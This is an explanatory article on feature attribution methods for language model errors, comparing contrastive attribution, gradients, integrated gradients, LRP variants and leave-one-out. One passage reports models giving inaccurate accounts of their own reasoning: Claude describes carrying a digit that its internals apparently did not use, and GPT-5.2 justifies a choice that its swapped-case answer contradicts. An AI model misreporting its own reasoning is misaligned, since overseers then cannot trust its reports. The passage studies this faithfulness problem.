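# Feature Attribution for Explaining Language Model Errors, and Whether It Is Faithful on Realistic Benchmarks

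## What it means to attribute a model's error to its input

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model did with a particular input. Each method gives every part of the input an attribution score, which measures how strongly that part pushed the model towards a chosen output. For language models, the parts are words or pieces of words. Researchers often use these methods to find out which words in the prompt led the model to make a mistake.

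*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mistake by Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A user planning a trip to Japan asks for an itinerary in a Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The model begins "In the land of thy golden halls," and so breaks the rule after seven words. The output alone doesn't show which of several explanations is right. Shakespearean verse is full of commas, so the style request may have caused the error. The word "commas" in the prompt may have made a comma more likely. Or the prompt may have had little effect, and the model punctuated its own phrase the way such phrases usually end.

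### Tokens, logits and attention sinks

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn revises these lists. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw information from earlier positions, taking more from some than from others. Through attention, an instruction in the prompt to avoid commas can affect what the model writes after "halls" many tokens later.

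After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit $\ell(t)$, the raw score for token $t$ as the next token. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities by dividing $e^{\ell(t)}$ for each token by the sum of $e^{\ell(t')}$ over all tokens $t'$ in the vocabulary. The model writes one token, adds it to its input and repeats the process. So by the time the comma appears, the input includes "In the land of thy golden halls" as well as the user's request, and those seven words also get attribution scores.

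Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models give a great deal of attention to certain positions, typically the first token, whatever it happens to be. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it affects how people read attention scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likens its role to a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. Sinks may be useful because, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), attention that goes to the first token does not mix the other tokens together, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the text. The same paper finds stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

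Sinks often receive attribution scores so large that the other tokens' scores are hard to see in a heatmap (a picture of the input with each token coloured by its score). Tan and colleagues therefore grey out the first token and other formatting tokens, and scale the remaining scores to the largest among them. This makes the heatmap readable but leaves out the sink, which may contribute to the output. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews sinks in language and vision-language models, cites a recent argument that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

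### Why this token rather than that one

An attribution score is always defined for a specific input token and a specific output. An attribution method divides a single number among the input tokens, and someone has to choose that number first because the question "Why did the model write this answer?" doesn't specify one.

The comma's logit is a poor choice of quantity to attribute, because a word can raise it without making the comma more likely. Suppose some word in the prompt raised every logit in the vocabulary by 2. The probabilities would not change, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax, but the word would still get a large score for the comma's logit. Real cases are less extreme, but much of what supports a comma after "halls" also supports the other plausible next tokens.

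Contrastive attribution gets round this by naming an alternative. The target token is the wrong token that the model wrote, here ",". The contrast token is a better one that it could have written in the same place, here " and". The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{target}) - \ell(\text{contrast})$$

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels in the subtraction. The ratio of the wrong token's probability to the correct token's is $e^{\Delta\ell}$, so the two are equally likely when the difference is 0, and the wrong token is about 2.7 times as likely when it is 1. Tan and colleagues analyse only failures in which the difference is above 1, partly because running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

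A positive score now means that the input token pushed the model towards the comma, and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards " and". If the instruction influenced the model as intended, "commas" should have a negative score.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to language models. Philosophers had long discussed explanations of the form "why this rather than that", and Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had built a version for text classifiers, which choose among a handful of labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice determines grammar, tense and meaning at once. Yin and Neubig argued that ordinary attribution combines the evidence for all of these. In their example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop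 the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods tend to put the most weight on the last word, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". Contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when explaining why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

They made contrastive versions of three existing methods, two that use gradients and one that blanks out input tokens one at a time. The first of their two tests used BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. They wrote rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". A good explanation should rank the marked word high. The contrastive versions did better on GPT-2. The average of one divided by the marked word's rank rose from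 0.58 to 0.64 for one gradient method and from 0.61 to 0.65 for blanking. Random scores reached 0.58, so the margins are slim.

In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed, with or without an explanation, which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They made 4,000 guesses, and GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word in half of the examples.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses, all examples (%) | GPT-2 right (%) | GPT-2 wrong (%) |
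|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 |
| Blanking out tokens | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive blanking | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 |

The contrastive versions helped, and the improvement was significant under Yin and Neubig's statistical model. The last column is the relevant one for errors, and random guessing would score 50. The grammar test results were also weaker for errors. Contrastive explanations did better for every method and every measure when GPT-2 preferred the grammatical word, but Yin and Neubig could not say which kind was better when it preferred the ungrammatical one.

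That second result is hard to interpret because the rules mark the word that should determine the grammar, whether or not that word influenced the model. If GPT-2 preferred "herself" because "teenagers" had no effect on its choice, an accurate explanation would give "teenagers" a low score, and the test would penalise that explanation.

### Faithful, plausible, and faithful in two senses

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They warn against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because these record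 what the model should have done, and researchers should be able to explain wrong predictions just as they explain right ones.

Usefulness is also an unreliable test of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with an invented system. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users do better at their task because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights show what influenced the model. The student experiment above comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the students had to predict GPT-2's output whether it was right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify. They suggest that researchers ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

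Attribution scores can be called "faithful" in two senses. They may correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the input, for example that deleting the high-scoring tokens removes the comma. Or they may reflect the steps the model took internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer.

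Attribution scores can predict how a model's answer changes when its input changes without showing how the model computed the answer. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59, and each number is scored by how far the answer falls when a zero replaces it. The scores are 36 and 59, and they predict the result of zeroing either number or both. The model might have reached 95 as a schoolchild would, by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a different procedure in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine at the end. Both procedures would produce exactly the same scores. The paper cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts, but this example only requires both procedures to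 be possible.

This undercuts the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. It also limits what input scores can be, because a list of scores contains no intermediate steps and is at best the end product of a calculation that followed those steps backwards. An attribution graph, which diagrams how influence passes between hidden states from layer to layer, at least has steps to compare.

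Even the first sense is imprecise, because it depends on which changes to the input count. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures, each of which alters the input differently, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Which sense of attribution matters depends on the intended repair. A user who only wants an itinerary without commas can reword the prompt, and needs only scores that predict the effect of rewording. A developer who wants the model to stop ignoring such instructions needs to know what went wrong inside the model. Tan and colleagues point out that similar errors can have different internal causes: too little weight on words that matter, too much on words that don't, or a bias in the model's internal representations that depends little on the prompt.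 Shanklin and colleagues note that an explanation that identifies the wrong cause can misdirect the fix.

### Why errors are a hard case

A reader can check attribution scores against common sense only when the model is right. Even then the check proves little, although a heatmap that gave the obvious word a low score would be suspicious.

A strongly negative score for the word "commas" in the itinerary prompt would mean that the instruction discouraged commas but something stronger outweighed it. A strongly positive score would mean that mentioning commas encouraged the model to use one. A near-zero score is ambiguous. The model may have disregarded the instruction, in which case the score explains the error, or the instruction may have had an effect that the method failed to detect. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, and the first explanation is satisfying enough that few people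 would check the second.

Among the failures that Tan and colleagues felt able to explain, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. This pattern is hard to interpret because the heatmap alone cannot show whether the model neglected those words or the attribution method missed their influence.

### Asking the model, and finding the step that failed

Asking the model why it wrote a comma would be simpler, but its explanation may not be reliable. When Anthropic asked Claude how it got 95 for the sum, Claude described carrying the 1. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to distrust such explanations: a model produces them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process.

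*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. They also helped more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but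 it chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were swapped.

So self-explanations have some faithfulness in the predictive sense. The experiment did not test faithfulness in the other sense, and it did not examine the models' wrong answers separately. A self-explanation written in prose also does not assign a number to each token of the prompt.

Failure attribution is a separate line of research on locating where a failed run went wrong in agents, systems in which one or more language models work through a task in many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error caused the system to fail. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a stricter condition, the earliest step after which no continuation could have succeeded, and also requires identifying the agent that took it. Failure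 attribution therefore identifies a step in a transcript but doesn't explain what in the input led the model to err there.

Token attribution needs a target token before it can begin. Tan and colleagues borrow the earliest-error rule from this research and choose the first token at which the model leaves a correct path. In the itinerary, that token is the first comma, which is easy to spot. In their agent tasks, where inputs average more than 12,000 tokens, they needed four other language models to propose the token and human annotators to check the proposals.

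## Gradient and relevance-propagation methods

One family of attribution methods uses calculus to divide the logit difference $\Delta\ell$ among the input tokens. These methods run the model on the prompt, then work backwards through the same calculation to find how $\Delta\ell$ depends on each token. Each new method fixed a fault in an earlier one, but most of the fixes added a new assumption.

The number to be explained, $f$, can be a logit or a logit difference. The model first turns each token $t$ into an embedding $x_t$, a list of numbers (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta). The slopes that follow are with respect to these numbers, since a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

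### The plain gradient

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ lists the slope of $f$ with respect to each number in $x_t$, which is the rate at which $f$ changes when that number changes slightly. Training a neural network requires slopes of the same kind, so standard software can already compute them all in a single backward pass.

A token needs one score rather than 2,048. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, add up either the absolute values of the slopes or their squares:

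$$R_t = \|\nabla_{x_t} f\|_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \|\nabla_{x_t} f\|_2^2$$

Neither sum can be negative, so in the itinerary example, the score for "commas" could show that the comma's lead over " and" was sensitive to that word, but not whether the word increased or reduced the lead.

A worse problem is that gradients only describe the effect of small changes. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so a gradient-based score gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. This problem is called saturation. Something similar could happen if a prompt bans commas in three places and any one of the bans is enough to suppress them. Weakening one ban slightly would change nothing, so all three could get scores near zero.

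### Gradient times input

The next method multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the results:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,k}}\, x_{t,k}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a signed score, which is exact for a linear function. If $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the inputs are 2 and 1, the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the output, 4. This doesn't hold for curved functions. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the score is 18, twice the output of 9. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation, because an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still gets a score of 0.

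Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain a component that makes matters worse. They repeatedly normalise their hidden states, which means dividing each one by a measure of its own size. A simplified version with two inputs is

$$y = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

With inputs 3 and 4, $y$ is 0.6. The slopes are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 rather than 0.6. The scores add up to 0 for any inputs, because scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves $y$ unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that existing explanation methods can badly violate conservation, the requirement that scores add up to the output, when applied to transformers.

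Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point to another weakness of gradient times input, called gradient shattering. In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, which makes the scores noisy. The method performed poorly when Arras and colleagues tested whether scores highlight the subject of a sentence when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input put the subject among its two top-scoring tokens 26% of the time, compared with 28% for random scores.

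### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method that deals with saturation by measuring slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the slopes on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

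$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ runs over the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over its own numbers.

For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output, $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

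Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Achtibat and colleagues used 20. In the example, nine of 20 evenly spaced points fall on the rising part and one falls exactly on the kink, so the estimate is 0.9 or 1, depending on which slope the software uses at the kink. A language model's slopes vary much less regularly, and each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

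### What the baseline does to the scores

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, so their total depends on the baseline. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. Suppose the comma leads " and" by 2 logits in the itinerary and would already lead by 1.5 after the baseline text. The scores then add up to only the remaining 0.5. If the model tends to put a comma after a phrase like that whatever the prompt, the baseline output already includes most of this tendency, so the scores mostly omit it, even though it may be the main cause of the error.

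The baseline also affects how the method divides the total between inputs. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, so the output is 6. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each input gets a score of 3. From $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 6. The total is the same because the output at both baselines is 0. The second baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 0 because the formula multiplies by the difference between an input and its baseline value, which is 0 for $x_1$.

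For images, a black picture is an obvious baseline, although a poor one if the dark areas matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros for text. It is easy to use, but an embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any ordinary word, and neither do the points on the path towards it. The method therefore averages slopes at inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several other options:

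- The average input, which for text could be the average embedding. This is closer to real words than zeros are, but it still isn't one.
- Samples from the training data, with the scores averaged over many of them. These are real text, though each sample needs its own path.
- A reference designed for the case, such as a paraphrase of the sentence.

The last option can give a score a precise meaning. If we replace "commas" in the itinerary prompt with "emojis", assuming that each is a single token, and use the altered prompt as the baseline, every other token matches its baseline value and gets a score of exactly 0. The score for "commas" is then the whole change in $\Delta\ell$ between banning emojis and banning commas. This is informative, but it doesn't measure the effect of the Shakespearean style, and running the model on both prompts would give the same number.

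There is no mathematical test for the right baseline. Arras and colleagues excluded integrated gradients from their comparison partly because someone explaining a real prediction has no correct answer against which to tune the baseline. They add that the choice of baseline greatly affected the quality of explanations in earlier experiments with images, and that zeros may not be the best choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method has a reference point, whether or not its users choose one.

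### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for image classifiers. It treats the network as a chain of small operations and divides the output among the inputs of each operation in turn, from the last layer back to the first. The attribution score in LRP is called "relevance".

The software first runs the model and stores the intermediate values. It then gives the output a relevance equal to its own value, such as $\Delta\ell$. Most of a network's operations are linear: a neuron, meaning a single number $z_j$ in some layer, is a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, the epsilon rule shares it among those numbers in proportion to what each contributed to the sum:

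$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The outer sum is there because one number usually feeds many neurons and collects relevance from all of them.

Suppose a neuron adds contributions of 6 and −2 to get 4, and later layers have given it a relevance of 8. The first input gets $6/4 \times 8 = 12$ and the second gets $-2/4 \times 8 = -4$. These sum to 8, so relevance is conserved, even though the first share exceeds the total. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become very large. For example, contributions of 100 and −99.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator limits this but loses a little relevance. The constant term $b_j$, which belongs to no input, also absorbs some.

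Between linear operations, networks apply a nonlinear activation function to each number separately. Each function has one input and one output, so LRP assigns all of the output's relevance to the input. This also avoids the problem in the saturation example. At $x = 2$, the function $\min(x, 1)$ outputs 1, and LRP passes a relevance of 1 back to $x$, as integrated gradients did.

The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, but zero implicitly serves as one. Giving all of the relevance to the input amounts to replacing the function's curve with a straight line from zero to the actual point and using that line's slope. Users also have some freedom in how they apply the rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scores can depend on how a function is written as well as on what it computes.

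### Two ways through attention

The rules above don't cover attention. At each position, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Both the weights and the values depend on the input. Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the epsilon rule separately to each factor in the products $a_i v_i$ doubles the total relevance.

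*XAI for Transformers* proposed the simpler solution, now known as CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. The product of weights and values is then linear in the values, so the epsilon rule applies and all the relevance flows through the values. CP-LRP also treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant. In the earlier example with inputs 3 and 4, holding the divisor at 5 gives $x_1$ a score of $3/5 = 0.6$ and $x_2$ a score of 0, so the total is correct again.

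CP-LRP shows what information attention moved, but not why attention selected it. For example, a prompt might give the populations of two cities and ask about one of them. If the model answers with the wrong number, CP-LRP can highlight that number, but it gives no relevance to the word that drew attention to the wrong city for having done so. This limits its use for explaining why the model made the error.

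AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, includes the missing route. It splits the relevance of each product equally, half to the attention weight and half to the value. A relevance of 6 becomes 3 and 3, whatever the sizes of the two factors. The half that goes to the weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the raw attention scores $x_i$, and from there to the queries and keys, where the product rule applies again. With $s_i$ for the softmax outputs and $R^{\text{out}}_i$ for their relevance, the softmax rule is

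$$R_i = x_i \Big( R^{\text{out}}_i - s_i \sum_j R^{\text{out}}_j \Big)$$

If two positions have raw scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If relevances of 1 and 0 arrive at the weights, the first score gets $2 \times (1 - 0.88) \approx 0.24$ and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax with inputs of zero still produces equal weights, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. Earlier versions of LRP required all relevance to be conserved at the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on Llama 2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores reached about $10^{15}$, compared with 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

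The softmax rule brings saturation back. If the first raw score were 10 instead of 2, the model would put almost all of its attention on that position, and the relevance passed back through the softmax would fall to about 0.0005. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that relevance vanishes when nearly all the softmax weight is on one position, but they respond that the other half of the relevance in attention still flows through the values. This preserves the score of the token that received the attention. The word that directed attention there gets its relevance through the softmax, so it gets the least credit when its effect was most decisive.

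In one example, Llama 2-7b is given a passage about Mount Everest and has to predict the digit that follows "the 1922 expedition reached 8,". AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number in the passage. CP-LRP concentrated its scores on the token that marks the start of the text, a typical attention sink, and also highlighted several irrelevant words.

### Computing both in one backward pass

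LRP uses a separate rule for each component, and early implementations rewrote the backward step of every layer. Arras and colleagues prove that both versions of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly modified model, so this rewriting is unnecessary.

The proof starts with linear layers. Suppose each neuron's relevance is its value times its slope, $R_j = z_j \, \partial f / \partial z_j$. This holds at the output, where the slope of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. By the chain rule, the slope for a number in the layer before is $\partial f / \partial z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \partial f / \partial z_j$. Multiplying both sides by $z_i$, and writing $R_j / z_j$ for the slope on the right, gives

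$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$, so gradient times input is already LRP in linear layers, and only the non-linear parts need changing. We can rewrite each non-linear part so that its output stays the same but its gradient changes. To do this, software such as PyTorch can treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. Square brackets in this table mark those quantities.

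| Part of the model | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | True slope | True slope | True slope |
| Activation function $g(z)$ | True slope | $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ | $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ |
| Normalisation $x/s(x)$ | True slope | $x/[s(x)]$ | $x/[s(x)]$ |
| Attention weight times value, $a \cdot v$ | True slope | $[a] \cdot v$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}av + [\tfrac{1}{2}av]$ |
| Softmax in attention | True slope | No relevance | True slope |

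For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the rewritten function is $x \cdot [1/2]$. Its output is still 1, but its slope is now $1/2$, so gradient times input is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. For the product, the bracketed half contributes to the output but not to the slope, so each factor gets half the relevance. The softmax needs no rewriting for AttnLRP because its rule is already gradient times input, which is also why it saturates.

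This version doesn't divide by $z_j$, so it doesn't need $\epsilon$. It also ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. More important for long prompts, the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of tokens, whereas deleting tokens one at a time from a 12,000-token agent transcript would take 12,000 runs of the model.

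The same backward pass gives a relevance score for every hidden state. Tan and colleagues use these hidden states as the nodes of their attribution graphs, though finding how much relevance flowed between any two nodes takes further passes. Attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effects of interventions inside a model, also relies on gradients at hidden states.

### The case for AttnLRP

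Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for their study of benchmark errors because Achtibat and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was more faithful than the alternatives. That claim predates methods such as HETA, and it is based mainly on a test that blanks out tokens.

The researchers took 4,000 texts and set the token embeddings to zero one after another, while recording the logit of the model's original prediction. They did this once from the highest-scored token down and once from the lowest up. If the scores are good, the logit should drop quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The first two columns below give the average difference in the logit between the two orders for Llama 2-7b, which classified film reviews from IMDB or predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. AttnLRP's 10.93 on Wikipedia, for example, means that the logit was on average 10.93 higher when the lowest-scored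 tokens went first. The last two columns give the share of reading-comprehension questions for which the highest-scored token lay inside the marked answer.

| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia | Questions, Mixtral 8x7b | Questions, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
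| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and this version also weights them by gradients. It came closer to AttnLRP than CP-LRP did on Wikipedia, and it equalled AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL. Integrated gradients did much better than gradient times input on Llama, but much worse on Flan-T5-XL. The researchers ran integrated gradients with 20 points and default settings but tuned several other methods, so it may be capable of better results.

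AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP is large, but only some of it comes from attention. Llama's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* had not discussed such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding one factor constant. Replacing this version's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49. Replacing the feed-forward rules as well raised it to 10.93, so nearly half of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers.

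These tests provide little evidence about errors, because the question-answering test used only questions that the model got right, and the blanking test did not separate good predictions from bad ones. The Wikipedia prompts were 512 tokens long. Blanking with zeros uses the same reference point implicit in LRP's rules, which may favour AttnLRP.

Arras and colleagues provide a more independent check, using contrastive scores on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence has a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The table gives the subject's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank), the measure from Yin and Neubig's grammar test. ALTI-Logit also splits up the logit, but it doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers.

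| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |

AttnLRP performs best by a wide margin on Llama, the most recent of the three models. On GPT-2 it comes third, behind CP-LRP, and on BERT it does slightly worse than the plain gradient. Larger models from the same families gave broadly similar results. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes so much between models with similar components, so it is hard to know how well the Llama result applies to the Qwen3 and Olmo models that Tan and colleagues studied. The test also has the usual weakness of an answer key. It too used only correct predictions, and half of the Llama inputs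 were no longer than nine tokens.

You et al. got a different ranking when they compared attribution scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single token is removed. They tested BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. CP-LRP correlated better with the leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP did, even though AttnLRP did better when they removed many tokens in order of relevance. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule makes errors partly because it can spread relevance over positions that the model weights equally by default. The rule also relies on the slope at one point to estimate the effect of removing a token, which may be a large change. Integrated gradients was designed to address this second problem.

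### Access, memory and cancelling scores

All of these methods need the model's weights and intermediate values, so outsiders cannot use them on most of the strongest systems, where they can only send prompts and read replies. Tan and colleagues worked with open models below 8 billion parameters because of limited computing resources. LRP can run out of memory because it has to store or recompute intermediate values for the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues found that, for a 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, LRP needed more memory than a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors could supply. Methods that only run the model forwards fitted on the same machine.

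New types of layer also need new rules, and the choice of rule affects how accurate the attributions are. Mixtral 8x7b uses a softmax to select which of several feed-forward networks process each token. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rule for this one component with AttnLRP's, the share of questions for which the top attribution score fell inside the answer rose from 0.78 to 0.96.

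Another difficulty arises at the very end of the calculation. LRP gives a relevance to every number in a token's embedding, and a heatmap needs one score per token. Tan and colleagues add them up with their signs:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=1}^{d} R_{t,k}$$

This keeps the total correct, but large contributions can cancel. Suppose the positive relevances for "commas" in the itinerary prompt add up to 3.0, because mentioning commas makes them more likely, and the negative ones add up to −2.9, because the prompt bans them. The word then scores only 0.1. A word with positive relevances totalling 0.3 and no negative ones is coloured three times as strongly in the heatmap, although far less of the model's calculation passed through it.

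Adding up absolute values would reveal this case, but it would lose the direction of the influence and count noise as importance. It would also miss some cancellation, because each $R_{t,k}$ is a sum over many routes through the network, and opposite effects can cancel before they reach the embedding. Because of cancellation, a near-zero score for "commas" could hide a strong effect of the ban. Rerunning the model with the ban removed but the word kept would help show whether this had happened.

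## Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods measure a word's influence by changing the prompt, running the model again and recording how the output changes. They don't need gradients or internal values, so they work on any model that accepts a prompt. However, they require many runs, and the user has to decide what counts as removing a word.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one token and keeps the rest. If $x$ is the prompt and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same prompt without token $i$, the leave-one-out score is

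$$R_i = \Delta\ell(x) - \Delta\ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the comma in the itinerary leads " and" by 1.5 logits with the word "commas" in the prompt, and by 2.1 without it, the word scores −0.6 because its presence reduces the comma's lead. To explain a whole response rather than one token, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the drop in the response's log-probability instead.

The score is the measured effect of deleting one token, so it is faithful in the predictive sense for that deletion. It may poorly predict the effects of other changes, including deleting two tokens at once.

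### When the prompt states a fact twice

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat. The limit is 14 days, but two help pages in the prompt still give the old limit of 30, and the chatbot answers 30. Either page alone would have caused the error. With the rest of the prompt fixed, let $f$ be 1 when the chatbot answers wrongly and 0 otherwise.

With both pages in place, $f$ is 1. Removing the first page leaves $f$ at 1 because the second page remains, so the first page's leave-one-out score is $1 - 1 = 0$. The second page also scores 0 for the same reason, even though the pages together caused the error.

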